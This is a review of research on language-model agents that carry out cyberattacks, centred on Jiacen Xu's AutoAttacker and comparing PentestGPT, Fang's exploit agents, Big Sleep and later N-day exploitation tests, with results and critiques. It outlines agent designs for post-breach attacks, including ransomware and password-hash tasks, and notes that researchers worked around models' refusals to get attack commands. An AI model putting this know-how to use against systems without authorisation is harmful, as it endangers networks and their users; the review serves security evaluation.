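# Jiacen Xu's work and the debate on AI uplift for cyberattacks

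## Language models in hacking before AutoAttacker, 2023 to early 2024

Jiacen Xu is a computer-security researcher who has worked on detecting intruders in computer networks and, more recently, on language models that carry out attacks. In *AUTOATTACKER* (2024), Xu, Stokes and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to automate attack steps inside a test network. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), with Xu as third author, argues that assessments of the risk from such systems should account for more of what an adversary might try. Both papers are part of a wider debate over whether AI makes cyberattacks easier, for whom, and by how much.

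Xu earned two degrees at Shanghai Jiao Tong University before starting a doctorate at the University of California, Irvine, under Zhou Li. Xu's website, last updated in September 2024, lists mostly defensive work from those years: finding anomalies in records of what programs on a computer have done, and testing how well machine-learning systems withstand inputs designed to fool them. The entry *Jiacen Xu* in an online bibliography of computer scientists shows that the intrusion-detection work continued into 2025, by then using language models in the detector. AutoAttacker grew out of an internship at Microsoft Research in Redmond from June to September 2023. All five mentors Xu names for that summer (Jay Stokes, Geoff McDonald, David Marshall, Siyue Wang and Adith Swaminathan) co-authored the paper, as did Li and Xuesong Bai from Irvine.

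The field was very small at the time. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) covers 81 papers on language models that attack computer systems, of which only two date from 2023, compared with 37 from 2025.

### Attacks, agents and uplift

Most of this research is modelled on the penetration test, an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. The tester gathers information about the target, looks for vulnerabilities and uses one to get in. The post-breach stage begins after this first entry into a network. An intruder who controls one ordinary account will usually try to gain administrator rights, steal passwords and move to other machines. Security people call this "hands-on-keyboard" work because a human normally types the commands and reacts to the results.

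Researchers describe such attacks using ATT&CK, a catalogue kept by the American research organisation MITRE. It has three levels. A tactic is a goal, such as moving between machines; a technique is a way of reaching that goal; a procedure is exactly how an attacker carries out the technique. Xu and colleagues counted 14 tactics and 201 techniques in the catalogue's section on company networks as of January 2024.

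A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers. A one-day, or N-day, is already public, but some systems still lack the patch. Much of the testing instead uses capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, security exercises that a player solves by recovering a hidden text string, the flag.

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when it acts in repeated steps, using tools and reading the results. The software that makes this possible, called scaffolding, gives the model tools, memory and a way of planning. Two systems built on the same model can perform very differently because of their scaffolding, so it is hard to say what "GPT-4" can or cannot do in an attack.

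Uplift is what an attacker gains from AI beyond what existing tools, public information and skills already allow. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a machine through an old flaw for which a working exploit has been free to download for years. An experienced intruder saves a little time at most, because they could have done the same thing without the agent. But if the agent lets someone with no training break into machines they couldn't before, the uplift is large. The agent's success rate is the same in both cases, so judging uplift also requires knowing who is using the agent and what other resources they had.

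Experiments on people are rarer than experiments on models. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) studied a novice, new to offensive security, working on CTF tasks. The idea that beginners might gain most from AI is older. In *Getting pwn'd by AI*, Happe and Cito (2023) pointed to research on other kinds of work in which AI had helped low-skilled workers most, and hoped for the same effect in training new penetration testers. If they were right, the effect would presumably extend to beginners who attack systems without permission.

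### PentestGPT and its human courier

The best-known early system was PentestGPT, which Gelei Deng of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and his colleagues described in a paper first posted in August 2023. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2024) first tested how far models could get with almost no scaffolding. They took 13 practice machines from the training platforms HackTheBox and VulnHub and split the attacks on them into 182 smaller steps. A certified penetration tester typed in whatever the model proposed, errors included, and reported the results back to it. GPT-4 got all the way into five machines, GPT-3.5 into one and Google's Bard into two.

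The most common cause of failure was lost context, with 74 cases, compared with 55 for faulty commands. These models could process only a limited amount of text at a time, and a single scanning tool may print thousands of words. The models therefore lost early findings when they needed to combine them with later ones. They also kept working on whatever had come up last. On one machine, getting in required using weaknesses in two separate services, but GPT-4 found the first and never connected it with the second.

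PentestGPT divides the work among three modules, each with its own session of the language model, so that no single conversation has to hold everything:

- The parsing module shortens tool output, web pages and source code to the essentials.
- The reasoning module keeps a task tree, an indented outline of everything tried so far and everything still open. After each result it updates the tree, checks that only the lowest entries have changed (a guard against the model rewriting its own history), and picks the most promising open task.
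- The generation module receives that one task in a fresh session, expands it into steps and turns the steps into commands.

A human user runs each command on the target, enters the output into PentestGPT, and can correct the tree if it is wrong. By the definitions above, PentestGPT is scaffolding but not quite an agent, because the model never interacts with the target directly.

Using GPT-4, the system got into six of the seven easy machines and two of the four medium ones, while GPT-4 without the modules got into four easy machines and one medium one. The system completed 138 of the 182 steps, compared with 87 for plain GPT-4. Most of the gain came from the task tree. When Deng and colleagues removed the reasoning module, the total fell to 74, worse than plain GPT-4, while removing the parsing module still left 115. Neither the full system nor plain GPT-4 got into the two hard machines.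 Deng and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that the modules organise what the model already knows but don't add to its knowledge of vulnerabilities.

They also tested the system on ten machines then in active use on HackTheBox. The paper's introduction reports four successes, the number that Xu and colleagues cite, but the machine-by-machine results show five. The one-machine difference matters less than the scoring rule, which gave the system five attempts at each target and counted the target as solved if any attempt succeeded. Of the 50 attempts, 17 succeeded, and model fees for all 50 totaled $131.50. In a student-level CTF competition, the system solved 9 of 21 tasks, which would have placed it 24th among 248 teams.

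It is doubtful that a novice could have got the same results. The people at the keyboard were professionals told not to contribute ideas, but in the trials of the bare models they adjusted instructions written for an older version of a tool, and they used their own expertise to operate graphical programs. A beginner might have got stuck at those points.

Later researchers tested the system with most of that help removed. In *APT-Agent* (May 2026), Li, Abuadbba and colleagues compared it with their own automated system and a third called Script Kiddie, all running on GPT-4o. Each system had ten runs at each of seven weak services on a single, deliberately vulnerable machine.

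| System | Successful runs out of 70 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| APT-Agent | 59 | 84.29% |
| Script Kiddie | 34 | 48.57% |
| PentestGPT | 13 | 18.57% |

The human working with PentestGPT could only copy and paste or give simple prompts that followed the system's own feedback, and a run that needed more than three interventions counted as a failure. These rules severely handicapped a tool that passes everything through a person, so the comparison shows how badly PentestGPT does with almost no human help and gives little evidence of how much it helps a skilled tester. APT-Agent's 84% mainly reflects whether a model could operate existing tools reliably. A standard attack toolkit already contained working exploits for all seven services, and where the attack required guessing a password, Li and colleagues supplied a short list that included the right one.

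PentestGPT's first author has since revised his view of the original design. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the old system again on the 13 practice machines. It compromised five with GPT-4o and seven with GPT-5, while a redesigned version running on newer models compromised 12. They now regard summarising old output as a workaround for the models of 2023 that matters less as models take in more text. However, forgotten context still explained 18% of the 200 failed runs they examined across five systems.

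### Taking the human out

Happe and Cito, at TU Wien in Vienna, had meanwhile tried the opposite arrangement, with very little scaffolding and no person between the model and the machine. They tested privilege escalation, in which an intruder with an ordinary account on a machine becomes its administrator. A short program prompted GPT-3.5 for a command, ran it on a deliberately vulnerable Linux machine, returned the output to the model and repeated the process. This loop regularly gained administrator rights. Happe had more than ten years of experience in penetration testing, and he and Cito called watching it "eerie".

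The model's suggestions seemed to Happe and Cito to come from pattern-matching rather than from any understanding of the system. Individual runs varied a good deal. The model also requested lists of potentially exploitable programs but then did nothing with them, and Happe and Cito took this as a sign that either the model or their script could not plan several steps ahead. *A Survey of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity* (2024) stated more flatly that the model had failed at multi-step exploitation.

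Tests on one practice machine provide limited evidence, so Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023) next built a benchmark of 13 test cases in *Evaluating LLMs for Privilege-Escalation Scenarios*. Each was a fresh virtual machine, secure except for one planted configuration mistake. The researchers varied how much of its own history the model could see. In some runs they also added a one-sentence hint about the kind of weakness present, as a substitute for a human expert's hunch about where to look.

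GPT-4's need for those hints varied with its memory and the kind of weakness. With the smaller memory setting, it solved three to five of the 13 cases alone and eight with a hint. Doubling both its memory and the number of commands allowed raised its best unaided result to seven. GPT-4 found most badly set file permissions without help. It seldom looked for passwords that someone had left exposed or reused, but a hint raised its success rate on those cases from 0–20% to 60–80%. Weaknesses in scheduled tasks require the attacker to prepare something and wait for the system to run it. GPT-4 exploited these only with a hint, and rarely even then. Xu and colleagues describe the study as having 16 cases, half of which GPT-4 failed without hints. The number of cases differs from the October 2023 version, but the share it failed is close to that in its best unaided run.

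A later, enlarged version of the study compares language models with conventional tools and a human professional, which most of this literature does not do. On 12 cases, conventional automated tools succeeded in 8 to 16%. GPT-4-Turbo, a later model, solved 33 to 66% unaided and up to 83% with hints. A professional with seven years' experience solved 75% unaided. These may be the most useful numbers from the early work on the question of uplift. They suggest that a model could offer an intruder more than conventional tools but less than an expert could do alone, so people with intermediate skills would have the most to gain. But the study tested only one expert and no beginners. Happe and colleagues had also chosen configuration mistakes partly because testers tend to look for those by hand, while existing tools already detect outdated software well. This made the test harder for conventional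 tools than a typical network would be.

### The gap in early 2024

Other research on AI for attackers dealt mostly with phishing and writing malware, which come before a breach or at its start. Xu and colleagues found that research on the later stages was incomplete. PentestGPT could attempt many kinds of attack but needed a person to relay every message. The Vienna experiments ran unattended and tested a single kind of attack. None of these systems had tried to move from one machine to another, which is much of what an intruder in a company network has to do. Nobody had yet tested whether a language model could carry out a broad set of post-breach attacks on both Windows and Linux unaided.

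## AutoAttacker, March 2024, and how later researchers judged it

Xu and colleagues posted the AutoAttacker paper in March 2024. The system starts from a machine in a company network that the intruder already controls or can reach. A language model then writes each command, and the system runs it without a person relaying messages between them.

The researchers had first tried asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for attack commands. The models often refused, and the researchers had to find a way around the refusals. Even then, the answers were too wordy for a program to extract the command reliably, and the models lost track of where they were in the attack. In one trial, GPT-4 entered a Windows command into an attack tool that didn't recognise it. Even a typo can make a command fail, and one failed step can make the whole attack fail.

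### One round of the system

AutoAttacker defines a task by an objective and a description of the environment (what the victim's machine is and what access the attacker already has). It then works in rounds, each producing one command.

1. The summarizer takes the existing summary and the output of the last command, and has the language model merge them into a new short summary with a list of all actions so far.
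2. The planner gives the model the objective, the summary and a few examples, and requests exactly one next action. The answer has three parts: a sentence or two of reasoning, a label for the type of action, and the command itself. A simple checker repairs common syntax errors.
3. The experience manager searches a database of actions that worked in earlier tasks and retrieves the three most similar to the new one.
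4. The navigator puts all four candidates to the model, which picks one. The system runs that command, and its output starts the next round.

The loop stops when the model declares the objective complete, or after 30 rounds.

The search in the third step compares the reasoning attached to each action and ignores the commands. A separate model turns each piece of reasoning into a vector of 1,536 numbers. The system then scores two vectors *a* and *b* by their cosine similarity, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. In an example from the paper, a plan to get administrator-level access matched three earlier records of doing so with scores between 0.84 and 0.87.

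Xu and colleagues had the system do simple tasks first to fill the database. A complex attack usually shares steps with simpler ones, so the model can reuse commands that have already worked instead of writing new ones.

### Fourteen tasks and four models

The researchers built a small company network from virtual machines, with no internet access. It had Windows 10, Windows 11 and Windows Server 2016 machines in one domain, two Ubuntu Linux machines, and an attacking machine equipped with Metasploit, a widely used toolkit of ready-made exploits. They chose 14 tasks from the ATT&CK catalogue, preferring those for which an existing tool had a suitable attack. Five were basic, such as writing a file to a particular folder or gaining administrator rights. The other nine combined several techniques and included encrypting a victim's files, as ransomware does, and using a stolen password hash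 (a scrambled form of the password) to take over the server that controls the domain.

Each model attempted each of the 14 tasks three times, for 42 runs per model. GPT-3.5 completed three tasks at least once, with six successful runs at its best setting. It often produced commands for the wrong environment and couldn't determine whether it had finished. Two versions of Meta's open Llama 2 model completed no tasks, mainly because they lacked sufficient knowledge of the attack tools and didn't follow the required format.

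GPT-4 did far better. Xu and colleagues describe its success rate as perfect at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random. But their results table shows that GPT-4 failed one of three runs at exploiting Log4j, a logging library with a famous vulnerability from 2021, so it succeeded in 41 of 42 runs overall. They also write that GPT-4 needed at most 15 rounds for any task, while the table lists an average of 17 for ransomware.

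These are small corrections to a strong result, but with only three runs per task, luck could have affected the outcomes a lot. A task with a true success rate of 70% would still succeed in all three runs about a third of the time.

The Log4j task is also the best example of the system recovering from an error. GPT-4 tried to load an exploit that didn't exist, received an error message from the toolkit, searched it and found the right exploit. A person copying a single answer from a chatbot would have had only the invented name. The loop helped because the error message was clear and trying again took almost no effort.

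At higher temperatures the total fell to 39 of 42, as GPT-4 became more likely to try its own commands. When stealing password hashes, for example, it sometimes used a different tool from the one the researchers had told it to use, and failed. So the test partly measured how well GPT-4 followed instructions.

### How much of the plan came from people

Xu and colleagues wrote two kinds of instructions, or objectives. Detailed objectives list the individual actions of an attack in order, name the tools and include warnings about likely mistakes. Abstract objectives are shorter and leave out most of this. The main results, including the 41 successes, came from detailed objectives.

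The main results probably also came from a version of AutoAttacker without its database. The paper describes the detailed objective as the one used when there is no stored experience, and the average numbers of rounds closely match those listed elsewhere for that version. If so, we can learn little from the paper's best-known figure about the experience manager, the most distinctive part of the design.

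A separate test on the ransomware task shows what the parts contributed. Each row covers three runs with GPT-4 at temperature 0.

| Objective | Stored experience | Summarizer | Successes | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 | 7 |
| Abstract | No | Yes | 0 of 3 | – |
| Abstract | Yes | No | 1 of 3 | 10 |
| Detailed | No | Yes | 3 of 3 | 15 |
| Detailed | No | No | 2 of 3 | 15 |

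With the short objective and no stored experience, GPT-4 failed every time. It needed either a person's step-by-step instructions or a record of having done the steps before. The second option was less autonomous than it sounds, because the researchers had analysed the ransomware attack, identified seven simpler tasks that led up to it, and run those first. AutoAttacker still had to recognise which earlier action suited the current situation, but the researchers had already broken the attack into parts.

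AutoAttacker was autonomous in that nobody intervened during a run, a real advance on PentestGPT. An experienced intruder could write an objective and let the system type the commands. The autonomy is weaker evidence of what the system could do for somebody with no training, who wouldn't know which steps to ask for.

### What stored experience saved

Xu and colleagues also recorded what they paid OpenAI for each task. A ransomware run cost $4.04 with a detailed objective and $1.70 with an abstract objective and stored experience.

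The experience wasn't free, though. By the paper's own figures, the five basic tasks cost $3.28 together, and the two password-hash attacks that also preceded the ransomware cost $1.71 and $3.24. That makes $8.23 in preparation. Over *n* ransomware runs, reuse is cheaper only if

8.23 + 1.70*n* < 4.04*n*,

which first holds at *n* = 4. Someone who wanted to carry out both password-hash attacks and the ransomware attack once each would pay $9.93 with stored experience, and $9.30 by writing detailed objectives for all three.

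All of these sums are tiny compared with the cost of a professional's time. Saving an expert from having to write out the detailed objective would matter more. For that, the database would have to work on networks other than the one where the system collected its experience, but the experiments used only one test network.

### Weak defences and the advantage to attackers

The test network was deliberately insecure, with antivirus software switched off. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that security products generally detect and block Metasploit, and that a well-protected network might require different tools. They rated eight of the 14 tasks as highly stealthy, on a scale of one to three, but their experiment could not test those ratings. They also note that the 14 tasks cover only a small part of the ATT&CK catalogue, because setting up a vulnerable environment for each technique takes a long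 time.

They nevertheless expected the technology to change computer security greatly. Attacks on organisations might go from rare operations led by experts to frequent automated ones that require no expertise. They also argued that this would favour attackers, because an intruder needs a language model only for the short period after a break-in, while a defender would have to run a similar model continuously to catch rare attacks. Companies might then have to redesign their networks to be much more secure, which would raise costs and make staff less productive.

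The weak point in this argument is the assumption that defenders need a similar model to notice the intruder, when cheaper methods might be enough. Antivirus software already recognises the toolkit that AutoAttacker used. The paper also suggests that an attacker would probably keep the system on a machine outside the victim's network, to avoid handing the software to the defenders. Commands and results would then have to cross the network's border, where defenders already look for the traffic of human intruders. Defenders could also run a system like AutoAttacker occasionally as a penetration test, which the paper recommends, and fix what it finds.

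The asymmetry would become serious if automated attackers could evade ordinary detection and only a language model reading everything could spot them. AutoAttacker provides no evidence on whether this would happen and does not estimate what continuous monitoring would cost. Others, including the security researcher Chris Rohlf, take the opposite view of who gains.

### What other researchers made of it

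Later papers on automated penetration testing often list AutoAttacker among earlier systems, but a listing is little evidence of whether its results are reliable. A few also assess its design or experiment.

The most careful reading of AutoAttacker comes from Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023), the Vienna group whose privilege-escalation tests preceded it. *LLMs as Hackers*, the enlarged version of their study accepted for publication in October 2025, describes AutoAttacker's scope as similar to that of their own early prototype but broader. They object that even the abstract objective contains a detailed description of the task. For example, the supposedly abstract version of the password-hash attack still names the method and the tool. They also point out that the AutoAttacker paper doesn't explain whether the database starts empty for each task or keeps growing from one to the next. If it keeps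 growing, the order of the tasks would affect the results.

Xu and colleagues published example prompts but no source code, so Happe and colleagues could not settle such questions by running AutoAttacker and classed it as not reproducible. All six earlier prototypes in their comparison needed either missing material or a human operator to be re-run. Happe and colleagues also repeated the 100% success rate for GPT-4 without mentioning the failed Log4j run.

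Henke (2025) raised the same objection in *AutoPentest*, noting that both kinds of objective included several steps proposed by the user. Henke's own system, built on the later model GPT-4o, received only a target's address and the general goal of testing it. On three HackTheBox practice machines, it completed 15 to 25% of the subtasks, slightly more than a person using ChatGPT by hand. The experiments cost $96.20, compared with $20 for a month of ChatGPT.

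The tasks differed too much to attribute the gap between Henke's 15 to 25% and AutoAttacker's 98% to the missing instructions alone. Henke's system had to find its own way into an unfamiliar machine, while many of AutoAttacker's tasks began with access already in place. Still, the contrast suggests that the problem is much easier when someone supplies a starting point and a plan.

A third assessment concerns memory. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed the designs of automated penetration-testing systems in *Hackers or Hallucinators?* and found that AutoAttacker loses information by summarising repeatedly, which may lead it to stray from its plan or repeat itself. The criticism is reasonable, but GPT-4 could take in only 8,192 tokens (word fragments) at the time, too few for the full history of an attack. A lossy summary was evidently better than a history cut off at that limit, since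 removing the summarizer made the ransomware results worse. Happe and colleagues found something similar in their own system, where replacing the raw history with a running list of facts doubled GPT-4-Turbo's unaided success rate.

All three are judgements of the published paper. None of them is a replication, so the 41 successful runs rest on the original experiment.

### Later tests of the same design choices

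AutoAttacker's main claim to novelty was that it attacked across machines, but its test network was small. In 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic tested language models on much larger networks in a project called Incalmo. According to Peng and colleagues, the project used ten networks of 25 to 50 machines each, modelled on reports of real attacks and on earlier research. The goal was to steal important data or reach a critical machine.

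The models failed at these multi-host attacks until the researchers gave them a higher-level interface called Incalmo. The model specifies only a goal, such as moving to a particular machine, and conventional software translates it into exact commands. Another component tracks which routes through the network are open.

This helps explain why AutoAttacker benefited from stored experience. A model that picks a command known to work also doesn't have to write it correctly itself. Incalmo removes that task altogether and doesn't need an earlier success to copy from. Its results suggest that in 2025 models could often choose a sensible next move in a large network but couldn't yet reliably carry it out command by command.

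Other researchers asked whether specialised attack systems were still worth building. In *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared existing systems on 120 vulnerable software environments, disguised so that models could not recognise them from public sources. They measured progress by eleven milestones, from finding the services on a machine to moving to another machine. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, ran on Sonnet 4.5 without any adaptation for attacks and substantially outperformed all the earlier penetration-testing systems they evaluated.

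Scaffolding still mattered. Claude Code is scaffolding too, with tools and ways of managing subtasks, although its makers designed it for another purpose. Wang and colleagues also found that it had trouble keeping to a long plan and using specialised tools. They built CheckMate, which takes most of the planning away from the language model. Each possible action has stated preconditions and effects, so a conventional planning program can work out which actions are available and what should come next. The language model carries out the actions and updates the record of what is true. CheckMate improved on Claude Code's success rate by more than 20% and cut time and cost by more than half.

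AutoAttacker kept its plan in a paragraph of text that the model rewrote every round. CheckMate keeps its plan in a structure that the model can't accidentally lose or contradict, which addresses the loss of information that Peng and colleagues criticised.

For their April 2026 review, they also ran 13 open-source frameworks on 22 web-hacking challenges, all with the same model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They tested only systems with public code, which excluded AutoAttacker. Each framework had two attempts at every challenge, and harder challenges earned more points, up to a total of 130. More than 15 people spent four months reading the logs.

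Dividing the work among several agents helped little on the easier tasks. Three frameworks that in practice used a single agent finished in the top six. Two general coding agents with simple prompts, included as a baseline, scored 72 and 69, beating nine of the 13 specialised frameworks. An adapted version of PentestGPT came last with 18. However, the two best frameworks, with 88 and 83 points, used several agents. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the agents shared information and avoided conflicting advice. In the weaker systems, one agent would find something important without the next learning of it.

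AutoAttacker counts as a multi-agent system in their classification because its summarizer, planner and navigator have separate roles. These work in a fixed order and don't compete to direct the attack, so it would have avoided the worst of the conflicts. But everything passes through the summary, so any detail lost there doesn't reach the planner.

The review's results on external knowledge were even less favourable. Six frameworks could look things up in a collection of security documents, and Peng and colleagues reran each without it. Four scored higher without the collection, one rising from 42 to 57, and the other two lost only four and six points. The usual problem was that the framework retrieved advice about a different kind of target and the agent followed it. Such collections helped most when they held a tested exploit for the exact vulnerability.

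This finding is only indirectly relevant to AutoAttacker. Its database held commands that had already worked for the same system on the same test network, not manuals or articles, and Peng and colleagues treat that kind of memory separately from external knowledge. A bad match was therefore much less likely than in their experiment. On an unfamiliar network, though, old successes could mislead the model much as an irrelevant manual could.

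## Claims of autonomous exploitation from 2024 and the sceptics' objections

Xu and colleagues attacked their own test network. In the same months, a group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign made bolder claims about what GPT-4 could do to websites and to software in real use.

### Websites, one-days and teams of agents

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, built an agent from GPT-4, a web browser, a terminal, a code interpreter and six public documents on web hacking. They set up isolated sites with 15 vulnerabilities and told the agent to attack each one without identifying the weakness. GPT-4 exploited 11 of the 15 in at least one of five ten-minute attempts, and 42.7% of its individual attempts succeeded. GPT-3.5 exploited one, and eight open-source models exploited none.

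The group then ran the agent on about 50 real websites, choosing older ones that looked unmaintained. It found one flaw, on a site that held no personal information. Nobody knows how many of the sites had flaws, so this result isn't a success rate in the way 11 out of 15 is. But it is closer to what an attacker looking for targets on the open web would have experienced.

The cost figures have the same problem. Fang and colleagues estimated that a successful attack cost $9.81, compared with about $80 for a human analyst, but the $9.81 applies only if the site has a weakness. A run cost $4.19 on average. At that price, trying each of the 50 real sites once would have cost about $210 and found one harmless flaw.

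Two months later, in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, the group (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) recreated 15 published vulnerabilities in open-source software, mostly in web applications. Their agent, written in 91 lines of code, received the public description of each vulnerability and could search the web. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) within five attempts, and 40% of single attempts succeeded. Nine other models exploited none.

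Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited one of the 15 vulnerabilities (7%). It identified the right vulnerability in a third of the cases, so it also had trouble exploiting the ones it found. Two conventional tools, ZAP and Metasploit, exploited none, but the researchers couldn't run them on several of the vulnerabilities.

In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) tested whether a better-organised system could work without a description of the vulnerability. One agent explored a site and planned, a second assigned the work, and six specialists each attempted a particular kind of attack. On 14 web vulnerabilities published after GPT-4's training data ended, the team succeeded on 42% within five attempts, about twice the rate of a single agent. Its success rate on a single attempt was 18%. An earlier version of the paper, which Henke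 describes, reported a 53% success rate on 15 vulnerabilities.

Henke also objects to the term "zero-day", because these vulnerabilities were already public. The researchers made sure that the agents didn't look them up. They also gave the agents extra information, such as a user account, when an attack required it. The experiment therefore tested whether agents could find and exploit unfamiliar flaws in small web applications.

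### Rohlf's two replies

The most detailed criticism came from Chris Rohlf, who has worked as a security and software engineer since 2003. Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, complained that the first study had no baseline. Fang's group had not compared the agent with standard web-testing tools such as sqlmap and Burp, which already find and exploit the same kinds of flaws by trying many variations. Rohlf thought that, for several of the attacks, GPT-4 took about as many actions as he would expect from those tools, or possibly slightly fewer.

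Rohlf also objected that Fang and colleagues had published neither their prompts nor details of their test sites, so outsiders couldn't tell how hard the sites were to hack. The group had withheld this material to prevent misuse and offered it to researchers on request. Rohlf found the withholding strange, since the attacks were not new and security researchers generally share such details to help people build defences.

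In his second reply, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Rohlf (2024) reported finding public exploits for 11 of the vulnerabilities, most of them only a few lines long. The official US vulnerability database linked to these exploits, and the agent could search the web. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 only the description of one vulnerability, it failed because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits supplied. He concluded that GPT-4 acted as an intelligent scanner that joined existing pieces together, and that the study had not shown it writing its own exploits.

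This explanation fits the drop from 87% to 7%, since an agent without the description has no name to search for. But the description also identifies the kind of flaw and where to look for it, which could also explain the drop. Fang and colleagues published no logs showing whether the agent had downloaded an exploit. Running the agent with the descriptions but without web search would have distinguished between the two explanations.

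The later study of agent teams addresses part of the objection. Its agents exploited 42% of the vulnerabilities without looking them up. Two of the specialist agents had sqlmap and ZAP among their tools, but ZAP alone exploited nothing, so GPT-4 evidently contributed something by deciding where and how to use them. The study did not compare the agents with a person using the same tools, which would be a more useful baseline for uplift.

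Rohlf argued more broadly that an attack AI can carry out is not necessarily one that people "can only do with AI". This distinction helps guard against exaggeration, but it sets a stricter test than uplift does. An attack that experts could already carry out becomes more dangerous if AI makes it much cheaper or lets many more people do it. Rohlf accepted that language models can scale up work that used to take a lot of human labour, but he denied that this changed the balance between attackers and defenders, arguing that a good defence doesn't depend on knowing which tool or exploit the attacker is using.

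He thought that defenders would gain "orders of magnitude" more than attackers, through better detection of attacks and better code. The AutoAttacker paper had predicted the opposite a month earlier, but neither side had measured the gains.

Koshy (2024), in *Excellent piece by Chris Rohlf*, recommended the second reply to readers of Dailydave, a security mailing list. Two days later, Koshy wrote in a follow-up message that what matters is how quickly attackers can exploit a flaw compared with how quickly people can patch it. Rohlf's distinction doesn't capture this comparison, which had become central to the debate by 2026.

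### Naptime and Big Sleep

Some security researchers thought existing tests made language models look worse than they were. In CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests from Meta, a model was given the source code of a small program and had to produce an input that would exploit or crash it. It had to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning or trying anything first. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability-research team Project Zero, considered this unrealistically difficult, since human researchers form a guess, test it and try again.

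Their system, Naptime, gave the model a code browser, a debugger and a tool for running Python scripts. It also had a verifier, a signal that tells an agent reliably whether an attempt succeeded, in this case usually by checking for a crash. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps, and the model could make many separate attempts. These are GPT-4 Turbo's scores on the two tests:

| Test | Meta's published score | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
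|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| The same, without an easy unintended solution | – | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Google's headline comparison for the second test was 0.24 to 0.76, but 0.24 was the best score of any model in Meta's paper, where GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16. The 0.42 and 0.32 for Meta's prompt also come from a modified test that detected crashes more reliably.

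The tools greatly improved results on buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. GPT-4 Turbo's score with one attempt rose from 0.02 in Google's rerun of Meta's test to 0.71 with the tools. On advanced memory corruption, its score with one attempt was only slightly higher with Naptime (0.36) than with Meta's prompt and the better crash detection (0.32). Most of the gain there came from repeated attempts, which help an agent only if it can tell which one worked.

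Glazunov and Brand warned against reading too much into the scores. Every test program has a bug, and the input always reaches it by the same simple route. Much of real security research is finding where to look in a large system and working out what an attacker could control. They thought such tools still needed substantial progress before they would matter much to a security researcher's daily work.

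A few months later, Naptime had become Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind, and its agent found a real vulnerability in SQLite, a widely used database engine. According to Google Project Zero (2024), the team gave the agent recent changes to the code and asked it to look for related problems that the developers might have missed, rather than search the whole program. Running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the agent started from one change, tested several ideas and crashed the program through a bug only loosely related to that change. The SQLite developers fixed the bug the same day, before it appeared in an official release.

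A fuzzer is a tool that feeds a program large amounts of random or altered input to make it crash. Years of fuzzing had missed this bug, partly because the usual set-ups didn't include the affected code. The team then ran a fuzzer on the right code for 150 hours of processor time and still didn't find it. Even so, they thought a fuzzer built for this target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. By Rohlf's test, finding this bug was therefore not yet something only AI could do.

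In July 2025, Google reported that Big Sleep had discovered another SQLite vulnerability, which only attackers knew about and were about to use (Walker, 2025, *A summer of security*). Google's threat-intelligence staff had supplied the lead. Joyce (2025), who ran Google's threat-intelligence group, said in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that a person would otherwise have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand while knowing that an attack was coming. The main gain was therefore speed. Joyce added that the group had not yet seen a major incident in which AI did something humans couldn't have done.

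Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that two successive versions of the Chrome browser fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. A new agent system found a flaw that had been in the code for more than 13 years. Models also wrote candidate fixes for most vulnerabilities, and AI checks stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users in May.

The 1,072 bugs are the ones that were fixed, and Google doesn't say how many of them AI found or how many an attacker could have used. Outside researchers had also sent in many more reports than before, and fuzzing was still especially good at finding bugs caused by interactions between distant parts of the code. Even so, this is a clear change from 2024, when the Big Sleep team was comparing a single find with what a fuzzer might have done.

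### Exploits without a web search

Publishing a fix lets attackers compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the update. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Anthropic's models could do this. The most capable was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April 2026.

The models had no internet access, so they couldn't download a public exploit. For Firefox, they received the changes to the source code but not the developers' test for the bug. For Windows, whose source code isn't public, they received the old and new compiled files, an approximate reconstruction of the code, and Microsoft's short public notice. The Windows flaws were also newer than every model's training data.

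| | Firefox | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws that Mythos Preview could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Working exploits by Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Working exploits by Opus 4.8, a weaker Anthropic model | 2 | 0 |

The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in model fees, or about $2,000 each. Each one gave an ordinary account full control of the machine.

Rohlf's 2024 explanation cannot account for these results, because the model had no exploit to copy and wrote its own, some for difficult targets. But it had the patches, which show exactly what changed, while Fang's agent worked from a public description and whatever it found online. The two experiments therefore tested different skills.

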